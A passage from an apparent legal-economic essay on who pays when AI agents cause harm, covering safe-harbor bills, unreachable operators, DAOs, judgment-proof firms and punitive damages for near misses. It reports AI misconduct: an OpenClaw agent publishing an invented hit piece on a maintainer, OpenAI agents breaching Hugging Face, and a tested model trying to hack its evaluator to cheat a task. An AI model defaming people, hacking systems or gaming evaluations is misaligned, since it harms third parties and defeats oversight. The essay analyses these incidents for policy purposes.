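Under an intent rule, C does not use the harbor and saves $1 million. Under strict liability, C would monitor anyway, so the harbor prevents no further harm and shifts $10 million a year of losses from C to the victims. The harbor changes C's choice only in the middle row, where monitoring would otherwise not be worthwhile for C because it exposes C to liability for its staff's mistakes.

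This argument supports safe harbors where the fault rule is uncertain, which is roughly the current position of AI developers in the United States, but it weighs against a full safe harbor under strict liability. Aguirre's exemptions are safer in this respect because a supplier that qualifies is still liable for carelessness.

### Two safe harbors for AI

American legislators have already proposed safe harbors for AI developers. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act). It would make developers immune from civil suits over errors by their products when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses them to serve a client. It has not become law.

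In return, the developer must publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results and limits. It must also publish the instructions that shape how the product behaves, including the hidden text that the model receives before a user's question. The developer can withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each omission in writing. It must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product can fail. A developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity if the failure to update causes harm. The immunity never covers recklessness or willful misconduct.

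*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from Senator Lummis's office, argues that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that professionals would remain subject to ordinary malpractice standards.

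The bill's definition of a professional suits tool AI. It requires the person to exercise independent judgment when using the product, so the immunity arguably ends when nobody is supervising. If a clinic let an agent prescribe drugs overnight without a doctor's review, the developer could have trouble claiming immunity. E's system would not qualify, because E has no license and no client.

The bill's weakness is that it can leave injured third parties largely uncompensated. Suppose an engineer uses a careless developer's product to design a footbridge, and it collapses and causes $50 million of harm. If the engineer has $1 million of insurance and few assets, the victims bear most of the loss, because the developer was careless but not reckless and so is not liable. A developer with something to hide could also ignore the bill, keep its documents secret and risk liability under ordinary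 law.

California's SB 813 originally contained a much broader safe harbor, which was later removed. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the private certifiers the bill would create. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a first version in which certification gave near-total immunity for personal injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. In the committee's example, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue either the company or the developer.

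That version would also have failed the test of assembly. The committee read the defense as protecting any deployer or end user of a certified model. If A's model was certified, E could have removed the approval steps and escaped liability for carelessness, even though nobody had certified E's system.

Consumer attorneys objected that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, and that victims should not lose their rights when the standards were bad. A coalition of advocacy groups warned that the certificate could protect the developer of an armed AI drone that accidentally shot down an airliner. The committee feared that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. Trade groups complained about vague terms and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI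 safety* urged caution about who would judge whether a company was making a genuine effort. A year earlier, *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, had relayed a similar warning about "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits to avoid being sued.

The bill's protection shrank with each major revision:

| Version | What an audit or certificate does | If A's model had one |
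|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats claims unless the misconduct was intentional | A and E could both escape |
| April 2025 amendment | Creates a presumption that the developer took care, which contrary evidence can overcome | The victims would need evidence against A |
| Law of September 2026 | Counts as relevant evidence, but does not decide the case | A jury would weigh it with everything else |

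Later versions of the bill dropped the presumption, according to the digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up, by January 1, 2028, a system for approving independent auditors. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, and an auditor may take payment from the company it examines as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

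The final version offers developers the least, but it handles assembly best. If A showed the jury a good audit, the victims could reply that the auditor had never connected the model to a scaffold. If A expected that reply, it would have a reason to ask for this harder test, but only a weak one, because it can also decline to be audited. Illinois lawmakers instead passed a bill in 2026 that would make annual independent audits compulsory for large frontier developers, and a draft in Congress would require checks twice a year. Neither would cover A or C if it used SB 53's definition of frontier developers.

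## Assemblers who are anonymous, abroad or decentralized

E's victims at least know who E is and where to sue. Many people who run agents are harder to reach. A liability rule helps victims only if they can identify the defendant, find a court with jurisdiction (legal power over that defendant) and collect the money. Suits against anonymous operators usually fail because the victim can't identify them, while suits against foreign operators usually fail over jurisdiction or collection. A group with no legal form can make all three steps difficult.

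### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun, which belonged to an OpenClaw agent. Matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved. The agent researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

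Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that whoever deployed the agent was responsible in theory, but finding out whose computer it ran on was "impossible". Nobody has to register to run OpenClaw, the agent's software. No company could shut the agent down, because the software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

The operator later came forward but stayed anonymous. The agent had run on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator had switched between several companies' models, so no single company saw everything it did. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The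 agent ran for six more days after the post, and Shambaugh had to ask the operator to turn it off.

If the agent acted alone, a suit against the operator would rest on careless supervision, and the operator's own messages would be good evidence. If the operator directed the attack, the claim would be ordinary defamation. Shambaugh would have needed the operator's name to sue in either case.

### How a court can find a name

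A court can often discover what a private person cannot. In the United States a victim can sue "John Doe" and ask the judge for early permission to send subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence. The search would usually follow the records from one company to the next:

1. The site where the agent had its account supplies the email address and internet addresses it used.
2. The internet address leads to a cloud company or internet provider, which looks up the customer.
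3. If the customer gave a false name, the payment firm supplies the name behind the card.

Suppose finding an operator depends on four records, each with an 80% chance of existing and being true. The search then succeeds about 41% of the time. A second, independent chain of four such records would raise the chance to about 65%. Rathbun's operator switched between model companies, which kept each company from seeing everything the agent did but probably also left billing records with several of them. An operator who runs an open-weight model at home and hides their internet address leaves far fewer records.

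American courts also protect anonymous speech. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court held that a company suing over anonymous online posts had to notify the posters and produce evidence for its claim before it could learn their names. Shambaugh might have faced a similar test, while victims of a wiped database would have less trouble identifying the person responsible. Legal fees matter more than this test, because few people would pay lawyers to seek subpoenas over one insulting post, though the victims of a $2 billion loss would.

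Criminal investigators can go further. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, a service that hid the origin of cryptocurrency payments. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough to uphold his conviction. Determined concealment can therefore fail, though police rarely put that much effort into small harms.

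### Defendants abroad

Suppose instead that A is a company in Beijing, like Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K2.5. A's identity is known, but an American court may lack jurisdiction over it. The Constitution generally requires that the defendant have directed its activity at the place where the victim sues, and that the claim relate to that activity.

In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a metal-shearing machine made in England cut off four of a New Jersey worker's fingers. The manufacturer sold its machines through an American distributor, but the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction because the company had not targeted that state. A developer that posts free weights for anyone in the world to download has arguably done even less to target New Jersey. If A also sold access to its model to customers there, the victims' argument for jurisdiction would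 be much stronger.

A federal statute would help courts reach assemblers abroad. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court hearing a federal claim against a foreign defendant that no single state could reach may count the defendant's contacts with the whole country. Because the rule does not cover state-law claims, it would apply to suits under the AI LEAD Act's federal right to sue but not to suits under the Future of Life Institute's state bills.

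The victims must also serve the defendant, meaning formally deliver the court papers. In most of the countries where AI companies operate, the papers go through a government office under the Hague Service Convention, which can take many months. The AI LEAD Act would avoid this delay by requiring a foreign developer to name a US agent who can accept the papers before making an AI system available in the United States. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the Attorney General would publish a list of these agents and could ask a court to stop a developer that had not named one.

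Appointing an agent to accept legal papers does not by itself give a court power over the developer. Congress could give courts that power by treating the appointment as consent to be sued. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a similar Pennsylvania law, which treats a company's registration to do business in the state as consent to be sued there.

Problems with collecting judgments are harder to fix. No treaty obliges foreign courts to enforce American judgments, and many refuse to enforce punitive damages. Victims can seize a developer's American bank accounts or the money its American customers owe it, but a developer that gives its model away may have neither.

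Downloadable models also weaken the ban on deploying without an American agent. If the Chinese version of A ignored the rule, E would still have a copy of the model, and A would have nothing left to deploy. The rule would also burden people who pose little danger. If B lived in Brazil, the bill's broad definition of developers would require B to appoint an American agent before publishing a free scaffold.

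### Groups with no legal form

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that makes decisions by votes of people who hold its cryptocurrency tokens, and it often has no company behind it. Nobody has yet tested the DAO form in court for a jointly built AI agent, but three cryptocurrency groups have tested most of the arguments.

The founders of a trading platform passed control of it to Ooki DAO, a group of token holders. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, sued the group in 2022 for running an illegal trading platform. Judge William Orrick treated it as an unincorporated association, a group that can be sued even though it never formed a company. Because it had no address, he let the regulator serve it through the help chat box on its website and a post in its online forum. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022) explains that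 he also required service on two token holders whose identities the regulator knew. A flurry of discussion on the forum and Twitter suggested that the members had received the notice.

Jurisdiction was easier to establish than in A's case. Matsumura and Hopkins report in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* that the court relied on the platform's availability in the United States, votes by token holders living there, and the founders' promotion and governance work there.

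Nobody defended the CFTC's suit against Ooki DAO. In Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, a lawyer attributed this to the risk that anyone who appeared might be admitting membership, and with it personal liability. In June 2023 Judge Orrick entered a default judgment of $643,542 and, according to the CFTC (2023), ordered web hosts and domain registrars to take the site down. The CFTC had separately found the founders liable, as members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations. The default judgment carries limited weight as precedent because nobody argued the other side.

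Lido DAO pools its users' cryptocurrency to earn rewards for processing transactions, and keeps a share of the rewards. Andrew Samuels, who lost money on its tokens, sued the group and four investment firms under securities law. Of its three founders, one lived in Cyprus, one lived in the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, and the third's whereabouts were unknown. Judge Vince Chhabria's November 2024 ruling shows how partnership law can help a plaintiff when a court cannot reach the founders. In California, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners even if they didn't intend to be, and partners can be personally liable for the business's debts.

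In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a company appearing for Lido argued that Lido was only software that anyone could copy under an open-source license. Chhabria (2024) answered that Samuels was suing the people who ran one particular deployment, which had a treasury and more than 70 employees. He let the case continue against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, which had allegedly taken an active part in governance or planned to. He dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures, whose alleged role was much vaguer.

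Miles Jennings, a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz, complained that under this ruling even posting in a forum might make someone liable. DL News notes that at this stage Samuels only had to allege a partnership, not prove one, and Robot's dismissal suggests that the judge would require more than a forum post. Token holders have more reason to worry. Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, cannot see how to separate partners from other holders when every token carries a vote. In an earlier negligence suit over a $1.7 million loss, a federal court in California had found it plausible that every token holder of Ooki's predecessor was a partner.

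Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders cannot match them with withdrawals. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered money through it. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had no authority to sanction the parts of the software that nobody could alter any longer, because nobody owned or controlled them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

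A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev, one of the software's founding developers, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury found another, Roman Storm, guilty of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to break sanctions. American prosecutors also charged a third, Roman Semenov, but had not arrested him at the time of Storm's trial.

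The liability of contributors to a shared agent depends largely on whether they only write code or also run a business. Suppose 40 people run a trading agent together, vote on its strategy and split the fees, and it carelessly causes a $10 million loss. If they are partners and their treasury holds $1 million, the victims would normally have to exhaust the treasury first, and could then demand the other $9 million from any one of them. Goldman proposes forming a legal entity that protects investors, and Matsumura and Hopkins also suggest insurance. A company's liability shield would protect the 40 by limiting what the victims could recover.

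Someone who fixes a bug in B's scaffold and earns nothing from any agent faces a much lower risk of liability. California law also protects members of a nonprofit association from its debts if membership is their only link to them. Developers who give up control of an agent, as the Tornado Cash developers did with part of their software, are unlikely to make it unstoppable, because an agent needs a computer and a model, and somebody usually pays for both.

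### Making somebody else answer

Legislators could impose duties on the companies that an unreachable operator depends on. The table shows which of the victims' problems each measure would help solve.

| Measure | Finding the operator | Bringing someone to court | Getting paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by cloud and payment firms | Yes, if the documents are genuine | Only if the operator lives within reach | Only up to what the operator has |
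| Shutdown orders to hosts | Not needed | Yes, if the host is within reach | No, but further damage may stop |
| Registry of agents and their owners | Only if the operator registers | No | No |
| Required US agent for foreign developers | Not needed | Makes service easier | No |
| Liability on the nearest solvent supplier | Not needed | Yes | Yes |

#### Hosts, cloud companies and payment firms

Banks already have to check who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar requirement for American cloud companies with foreign customers. If D had to verify every customer, E's victims could use a subpoena to find out who E is.

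Tort law gives these companies little reason to verify their customers voluntarily. Law360's *OKCoin Beats $2M Hacker Crypto Theft Suit* reports that a federal judge in California permanently dismissed claims that a cryptocurrency exchange had enabled thieves, because its alleged lack of safeguards did not make it liable for the losses. A legislature would therefore have to create the duty. If D failed to record E's name, the victims lost their chance to recover E's $50,000, so charging D the full $2 billion would punish D as if the missing record had caused the disaster. A fixed fine for each unverified customer would be fairer.

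Identity checks also expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Some people used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without revealing their finances, and a dissident may need to rent a server under another name. Databases of identity documents attract hackers. An independent body could limit the harm by holding the names and releasing one only on a court order. In cases about speech, the court would first apply a test like the one in *Dendrite*.

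#### Registries

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would set up a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission. His office's summary, *AI AGENT Act*, describes a bill mainly about competition. Agents would gain secure access to large online platforms, and in return would have to act loyally toward their users and show websites that they have valid authorization. This access could persuade ordinary businesses to register. But the registry would approve products, so it would not identify everyone who runs a copy of an approved shopping agent.

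Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to write standards for tamper-proof logs and for a continuous inventory of the agents an organization deploys. Gottheimer wants companies to "know exactly who's behind" the agents. An inventory could have helped OpenAI discover sooner that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. It would not have helped identify Rathbun's operator, who could have ignored the standards because they would be voluntary for most organizations.

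A registry would reach these assemblers only if websites turned away agents without a verified credential. GitHub, where Rathbun submitted its code, could require one, and matplotlib's rule about human involvement is a small private version of such a requirement. An agent using a human's account would still get through, so websites would have to check humans too, and everyone would lose some privacy.

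#### The nearest solvent supplier

When the AI LEAD Act makes a deployer stand in for a developer that cannot pay or be sued, the deployer owes what the developer would have owed and can then try to recover it from the developer. Suppose G builds its household agent on a model from the Beijing version of A, and a defect in the model burns down an American family's house. The family would collect from G. This is fair because G chose the model and could have picked a supplier with American assets or insisted on a guarantee. European law makes G answer for B's free code for the same reason.

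The rule doesn't help E's victims, because E is the deployer and has $50,000. They would need a rule that makes C liable. Earlier, when A and C were each 10% responsible and split E's unpaid share, each paid about $1 billion. If A is in Beijing and can't be made to pay, and C is jointly liable, C pays the full $2 billion. C's bill would double because of A's location, although C neither chose A's model nor knew that E was using it. C could reduce the risk by asking customers which other models they use, but E could lie.

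The rule could also push customers toward suppliers it cannot reach. If C raises its prices to cover the risk, some customers will switch to a free foreign model, and anyone harmed by those customers' systems will have nobody solvent to sue. Operators could also move from D to a cloud company in a country with no identity checks. The danger is greatest for general models, which anyone can download from anywhere, and smallest for products like G's, since a company that sells to Americans can be sued where it sells. A legislature could therefore make sellers of finished agents liable for the shares of unreachable suppliers, but make a component supplier like C pay a foreign company's share only if C helped design the system or ignored a specific warning about it.

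## Whether damages deter rare catastrophes

Even if victims find a solvent supplier and get it into court, it may be worth far less than the harm it helped to cause. This limits what they can collect and weakens the main argument for strict liability, which is that companies will take more care to prevent a disaster if they must pay its full cost.

### How limited wealth weakens the incentive

Suppose a company runs an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, an expected harm of $1 billion a year. A precaution that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk is worth taking, because it reduces the expected harm by $500 million a year. A strictly liable company that could pay $100 billion would take the precaution, because it would have to pay for the harm.

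Now suppose the company is worth only $10 billion. A court can take no more than that, so the company's expected payout is $100 million a year. The precaution would cut this to $50 million but cost $300 million a year, so the company skips it, even under strict liability. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company were worth at least $60 billion.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes this effect. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. E's case is more extreme. If E's system had the same 1% yearly chance of causing its $2 billion loss, the expected harm would be $20 million a year and E's expected payout would be $500. A precaution that halved the risk would save other people $10 million a year but save E only $250, so E would not pay more than $250 a year for it.

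Limited wealth also affects which precautions a company chooses. Suppose another measure would leave the annual chance of a disaster at 1% but reduce the harm from $100 billion to $20 billion. It would prevent $800 million of expected harm a year, but the company would save nothing, because a disaster of either size would bankrupt it.

Shavell distinguishes taking too little care from doing too much of a risky activity. Suppose the system earns the company $400 million a year. Even with the precaution, running it costs society $800 million a year ($300 million for the precaution and $500 million in remaining expected harm), so it does more harm than good. The $10 billion company keeps running it because it expects to pay only $100 million in damages.

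Such a company also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for liability that they would never have to bear. If E bought $2 billion of cover, the share would be more than 99.99%.

### When negligence does better

Shavell found that the lack of care is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. In the example, the precaution only halves the company's expected payout under strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes every precaution a court would require owes nothing, so the precaution saves it the entire expected payout. The precaution would therefore pay for itself once the company was worth $30 billion, instead of $60 billion under strict liability. Companies worth between $30 billion and $60 billion would take the precaution only under negligence.

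Negligence is less effective at deterring a company from running the system at all. A company worth $1 trillion would take the precaution, owe nothing, and keep $100 million of its $400 million in earnings, while the public bore $500 million a year in expected harm. Under strict liability, the same company would shut the system down. Weil similarly complains that courts ask whether a driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the danger.

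The advantage of negligence is also less general than Shavell's model suggests. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue that negligence may do better than strict liability, worse, or equally well, depending on what a precaution does and whether it requires money or only effort. For AI, negligence works only if a court can name the precaution the company should have taken, and Weil doubts that courts often could.

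### What joint liability adds

One of Shavell's remedies is to make other parties liable for what the injurer does. This reduces risk if those parties have assets at stake and can control the injurer's actions. Joint liability for component suppliers meets the first condition. Suppose A and C, each worth $10 billion, are both liable and split E's unpaid share. At a 1% yearly risk of a $2 billion loss, each would expect to pay about $10 million a year. If C could halve the risk by monitoring its customers, it would save about $5 million a year, compared with the $250 E would save from the same reduction.

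C would still ignore half the benefit, because the other $5 million would go to A. A and C could agree to share the cost of monitoring, but they may not know that E has combined their models. A has no control over E, so joint liability mostly affects how A tests its model and whether it publishes the weights.

Joint liability raises the limit on how much can be recovered after a larger disaster, but doesn't remove it. If E's system caused $100 billion of harm, A and C could pay $20 billion between them. A third company of the same size would bring the total to $30 billion, which would still leave at least 97% of the loss from a $1 trillion disaster unpaid. The collective fund that American nuclear operators pay into has the same limitation.

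### Charging for catastrophes that did not happen

Weil's answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is the punitive damages for near misses mentioned earlier, which would charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe while they can still pay. Weil calls this pulling the expected liability forward.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's punitive award, S:

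S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or deployed the system.
- CP is this victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the system.
- EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the expected injury would halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If it would reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
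- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

In the drug trial described earlier, N was $2 billion and 100 patients had equal injuries of $100,000, so each received $20 million. The last fraction made no difference because all the injuries were of the same kind. Suppose the system had also cost 100 other people $100,000 each through billing errors. If EP is 1 for the deceived patients and 0.2 for the people with wrong bills, EA is 0.6. Each patient would then receive about $16.7 million and each person with a wrong bill about $3.3 million. The total would still be $2 billion, but most of it would go to the patients, because their injuries came from the more alarming failure.

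In the formula, N is $1 billion a year for the $10 billion company. Suppose its system also has a 10% chance each year of causing an alarming $10 million accident, which Weil calls a warning shot. CT, the expected compensable harm, is $1 million. If the accident happens, the punitive award is $1 billion multiplied by ten, or $10 billion, so the company expects to pay $1 billion a year. The $300 million precaution would reduce this by $500 million, so the company would take it.

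This result depends on using the expected harm for CT. Weil defines it that way but then suggests that courts could estimate the harm the system has actually done, as his drug trial example does. CT would then be $10 million and the award $1 billion. At a 10% chance of a warning shot, the company would expect to pay only $100 million a year, and it would again skip the precaution.

### Too few warning shots

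The table shows the punitive damages the company would expect to pay each year as warning shots become rarer. The risk of catastrophe stays the same, and the company can pay at most $10 billion.

| Yearly chance of a warning shot | Award using expected harm | Expected payment | Expected payment if courts use actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
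| 5% | $20 billion | $500 million | $50 million |
| 1% | $100 billion | $100 million | $10 million |

The formula makes the company face the full risk when warning shots are common, but when they are rare, the award has to be so large that the company cannot pay it, and the judgment-proof problem returns. Weil concedes this weakness.

In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP), Weil argued that the scheme needs only a high probability of one warning before a given system causes a catastrophe. If a statute sets the rule in advance, even that warning is unnecessary, because companies will respond to the expectation of paying. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried about systems that either behave well or do terrible things and get away with them. Weil replied that such a system might also fail in an attempt to gain power, or pursue a goal so narrow that it has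 no reason to avoid getting caught.

Events in 2026 suggest that warnings are fairly common, at least for hacking. Porcaro notes that OpenAI's agents breached several public services besides Hugging Face, and that a model under test at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to break into the institute's own systems to find answers to an impossible task. But a court can award punitive damages for such an incident only if somebody suffers a compensable injury and sues. The institute apparently lost nothing, and Hugging Face might struggle to recover its losses.

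### Suppressing the small incidents

A company might respond by preventing embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train a system not to deceive patients in drug trials but leave whatever caused the deception in place. Weil designed the formula to remove the reward for this. If the company reduces the chance of a warning shot from 50% to 10%, its expected compensation payments fall, but each punitive award grows fivefold, so its expected punitive payment stays at $1 billion.

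The protection fails once the award exceeds the company's wealth. The company would save $900 million a year in expected punitive damages by reducing the chance of a warning shot from 10% to 1%, even if the catastrophic risk stayed the same. If courts used the actual harm instead, the company would gain from suppressing warning shots at every level in the table. In the interview, Weil said he was worried that companies might eliminate the smaller cases without solving the larger problem.

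Trout objects that harms closely related to an uninsurable risk may be hard to find. Courts could therefore struggle to estimate EP, which is meant to distinguish alarming failures from ordinary ones. A bad estimate would steer companies toward the wrong precautions. For example, if juries treated every billing error as a sign of impending disaster, companies would spend heavily on preventing such errors.

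### Noisy estimates

Weil suggests estimating N by testing a system for particular routes to catastrophe. Suppose evaluators estimate a 10% chance that a system could help someone build a biological weapon, and a 1% chance that it would do so if able. If the resulting harm would be $1 trillion, that route adds $1 billion to N. The total for the tested routes is a minimum, because the evaluators will have missed others.

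Juries would hear competing experts and choose a figure. Weil thinks random errors matter little as long as juries are not biased in one direction, because companies respond to the average award. This is true only if the company can pay even the largest award. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but half of juries would say $5 billion and the other half $15 billion. A company worth $10 billion would pay either $5 billion or $10 billion, an average of $7.5 billion. Random errors therefore weaken deterrence most when the correct award is close to the company's total wealth.

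Hindsight, however, could lead a jury that has just heard how a system deceived patients to exaggerate the danger that its developer should have seen. Weil's post says that evaluators should not let the accident change their estimates, since nobody knew at deployment that it would happen. In the interview he said juries could learn something from how a system failed, as long as they did not overreact.

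The economist Robin Hanson proposed a stricter scheme that would leave juries less discretion. Punitive damages would rise by a set formula with each item on a checklist of ways that AI could kill everyone. Weil objects that many of the items are matters of degree, that the formula weights them equally without good reason, and that the damages would track the actual risk only loosely. He would accept a statutory formula if its inputs were easy enough to estimate, but he doesn't think anyone has devised one yet.

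A statute would probably be necessary, because the $10 billion award in the example is 1,000 times the compensation and courts already resist much smaller multiples. Weil hopes a statute that gives companies clear notice would ease the constitutional problem.

### When nobody is left to sue

No one could collect damages after human extinction, but Weil's formula charges for that risk when a smaller harm occurs. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million in safety rules. At that figure, the deaths of eight billion people would be valued at $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80 billion to N. This excludes the loss of future generations.

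Weil compares this with a company's 50% chance of making $100 billion, an expected gain of $50 billion. At these values, the gamble is bad for the world but still attractive to the company, whose own expected loss from extinction is tiny by comparison.

By the same arithmetic, if a warning shot were certain, the $10 billion company could pay in full for an extinction risk of one in eight million, but not for one in a million. A one-in-a-thousand risk would produce an $80 trillion award, which no company could pay. Weil acknowledges that some risks are so high that even the award for a near miss would be uncollectable. Punitive damages can therefore deter small extinction risks better than large ones. A company that knew its risk was large would need another reason to stop, such as a refused license, a court order or the threat of prison.

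Weil would also make insurance compulsory, but he told AXRP that ordinary policies reach about $10 billion at most. His paper assumed that companies could insure losses up to $1 trillion. He would start with a low insurance limit, count harms above it toward punitive damages, and raise the limit for any company that showed it could buy more cover.

### Small firms in hazardous industries

No one has measured how AI companies respond to liability for catastrophes. The closest evidence comes from industries where one company's mistake could cost more than the company was worth.

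In 1973 Allied Chemical handed its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two of its former employees owned and ran. Allied supplied the raw materials and bought the finished pesticide. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and emissions sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company, then worth $32, never paid.

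Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, examined whether large companies commonly split off dangerous work into small ones. They studied work that exposed employees to hazards whose effects appear only years later, which gives a small company time to close before anyone sues. Using regression, they analyzed the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They linked a change in liability rules for such injuries in the early 1970s to substantial shifts in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that the practice may be a significant problem. They inferred the motive from the pattern of entry, so other reasons for starting small companies in those sectors could explain part of the pattern.

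Barney, Edwards and Ringleb found in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability* that companies facing liability for workers' exposure to hazardous materials were more likely to leave stages of production to other firms, and that small firms' share of the work rose. But liability does not always push risk toward small firms. According to *Growing Out of Trouble?*, companies facing new liability for carcinogens, especially financially weak ones, tended to buy large, unrelated businesses, which may leave more assets for victims to claim.

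### Strict liability and toxic spills

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin 1999) studies state laws that make polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites. The number of states imposing strict liability under these laws rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995, while the others required proof of negligence. The paper compares the number of people injured each year by chemical spills at plants in every state and the District of Columbia. The average was about 13 per state.

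In the simplest comparison, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it. The gap was still about 40% after Alberini and Austin allowed for lasting differences between states. One explanation is that states with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. When Alberini and Austin used past spills and other state characteristics to predict which states would adopt it, strict liability was instead associated with about half as many injuries. In states that had adopted it, spill injuries fell by about 10% in five years.

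The result deserves caution because it changes direction with the statistical method, though the explanation for the reversal is plausible. The findings about firm size are more relevant to E's case. In states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of manufacturing plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with a 1.24% increase in injuries, while the number of larger plants made no difference. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of larger plants instead.

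This fits the idea that strict liability moved dangerous work to firms that could not pay damages, but Alberini and Austin had no data on companies' assets and used the number of employees instead. According to the abstract of a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, small firms may have specialized in riskier processes but had not necessarily become more numerous. Strict liability may therefore have reduced total harm while concentrating the remaining harm among the firms least able to compensate for it.

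### Requiring money in advance

If companies have too little money to pay for the harm they cause, a government can require them to have assets or insurance before they start. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected payout is $1,000. With a compulsory $500,000 policy, the premium is $5,000, so the person takes more of the risk into account when deciding whether to go ahead. If the insurer can observe how careful the person is, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves the person $500, compared with $100 without insurance.

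If the insurer cannot observe how much care the policyholder takes, compulsory insurance can reduce care, because the policyholder has less to lose. A requirement to hold assets avoids that problem but excludes people who lack the assets, even when their activity is worth more than its expected harm. Shavell therefore finds that the best asset requirement is lower than the full possible loss. In E's case, a rule demanding $2 billion in assets would exclude almost every individual, including those running harmless systems.

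Underground fuel tanks, which can leak into drinking water, are a test case for deterrence. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue that small tank owners can escape fines through bankruptcy and that regulators cannot inspect every site, whereas insurers can charge more for dangerous tanks. Using 14 years of records from individual sites, Yin, Kunreuther and White found that leaks fell by more than 20%, or more than 3,000 over eight years, when Michigan closed its state cleanup fund and owners turned to private insurers. Owners had been covered under the state fund too, so the gain came from tying the price of cover to the risk.

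Texas began requiring its oil and gas producers to post a bond or equivalent cover, which made it harder to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) found that about 6% of producers left the market immediately. They were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, and environmental outcomes, including groundwater outcomes, improved sharply. The records of the producers that left suggest that the requirement removed many high-risk firms, although it may also have removed some careful ones.

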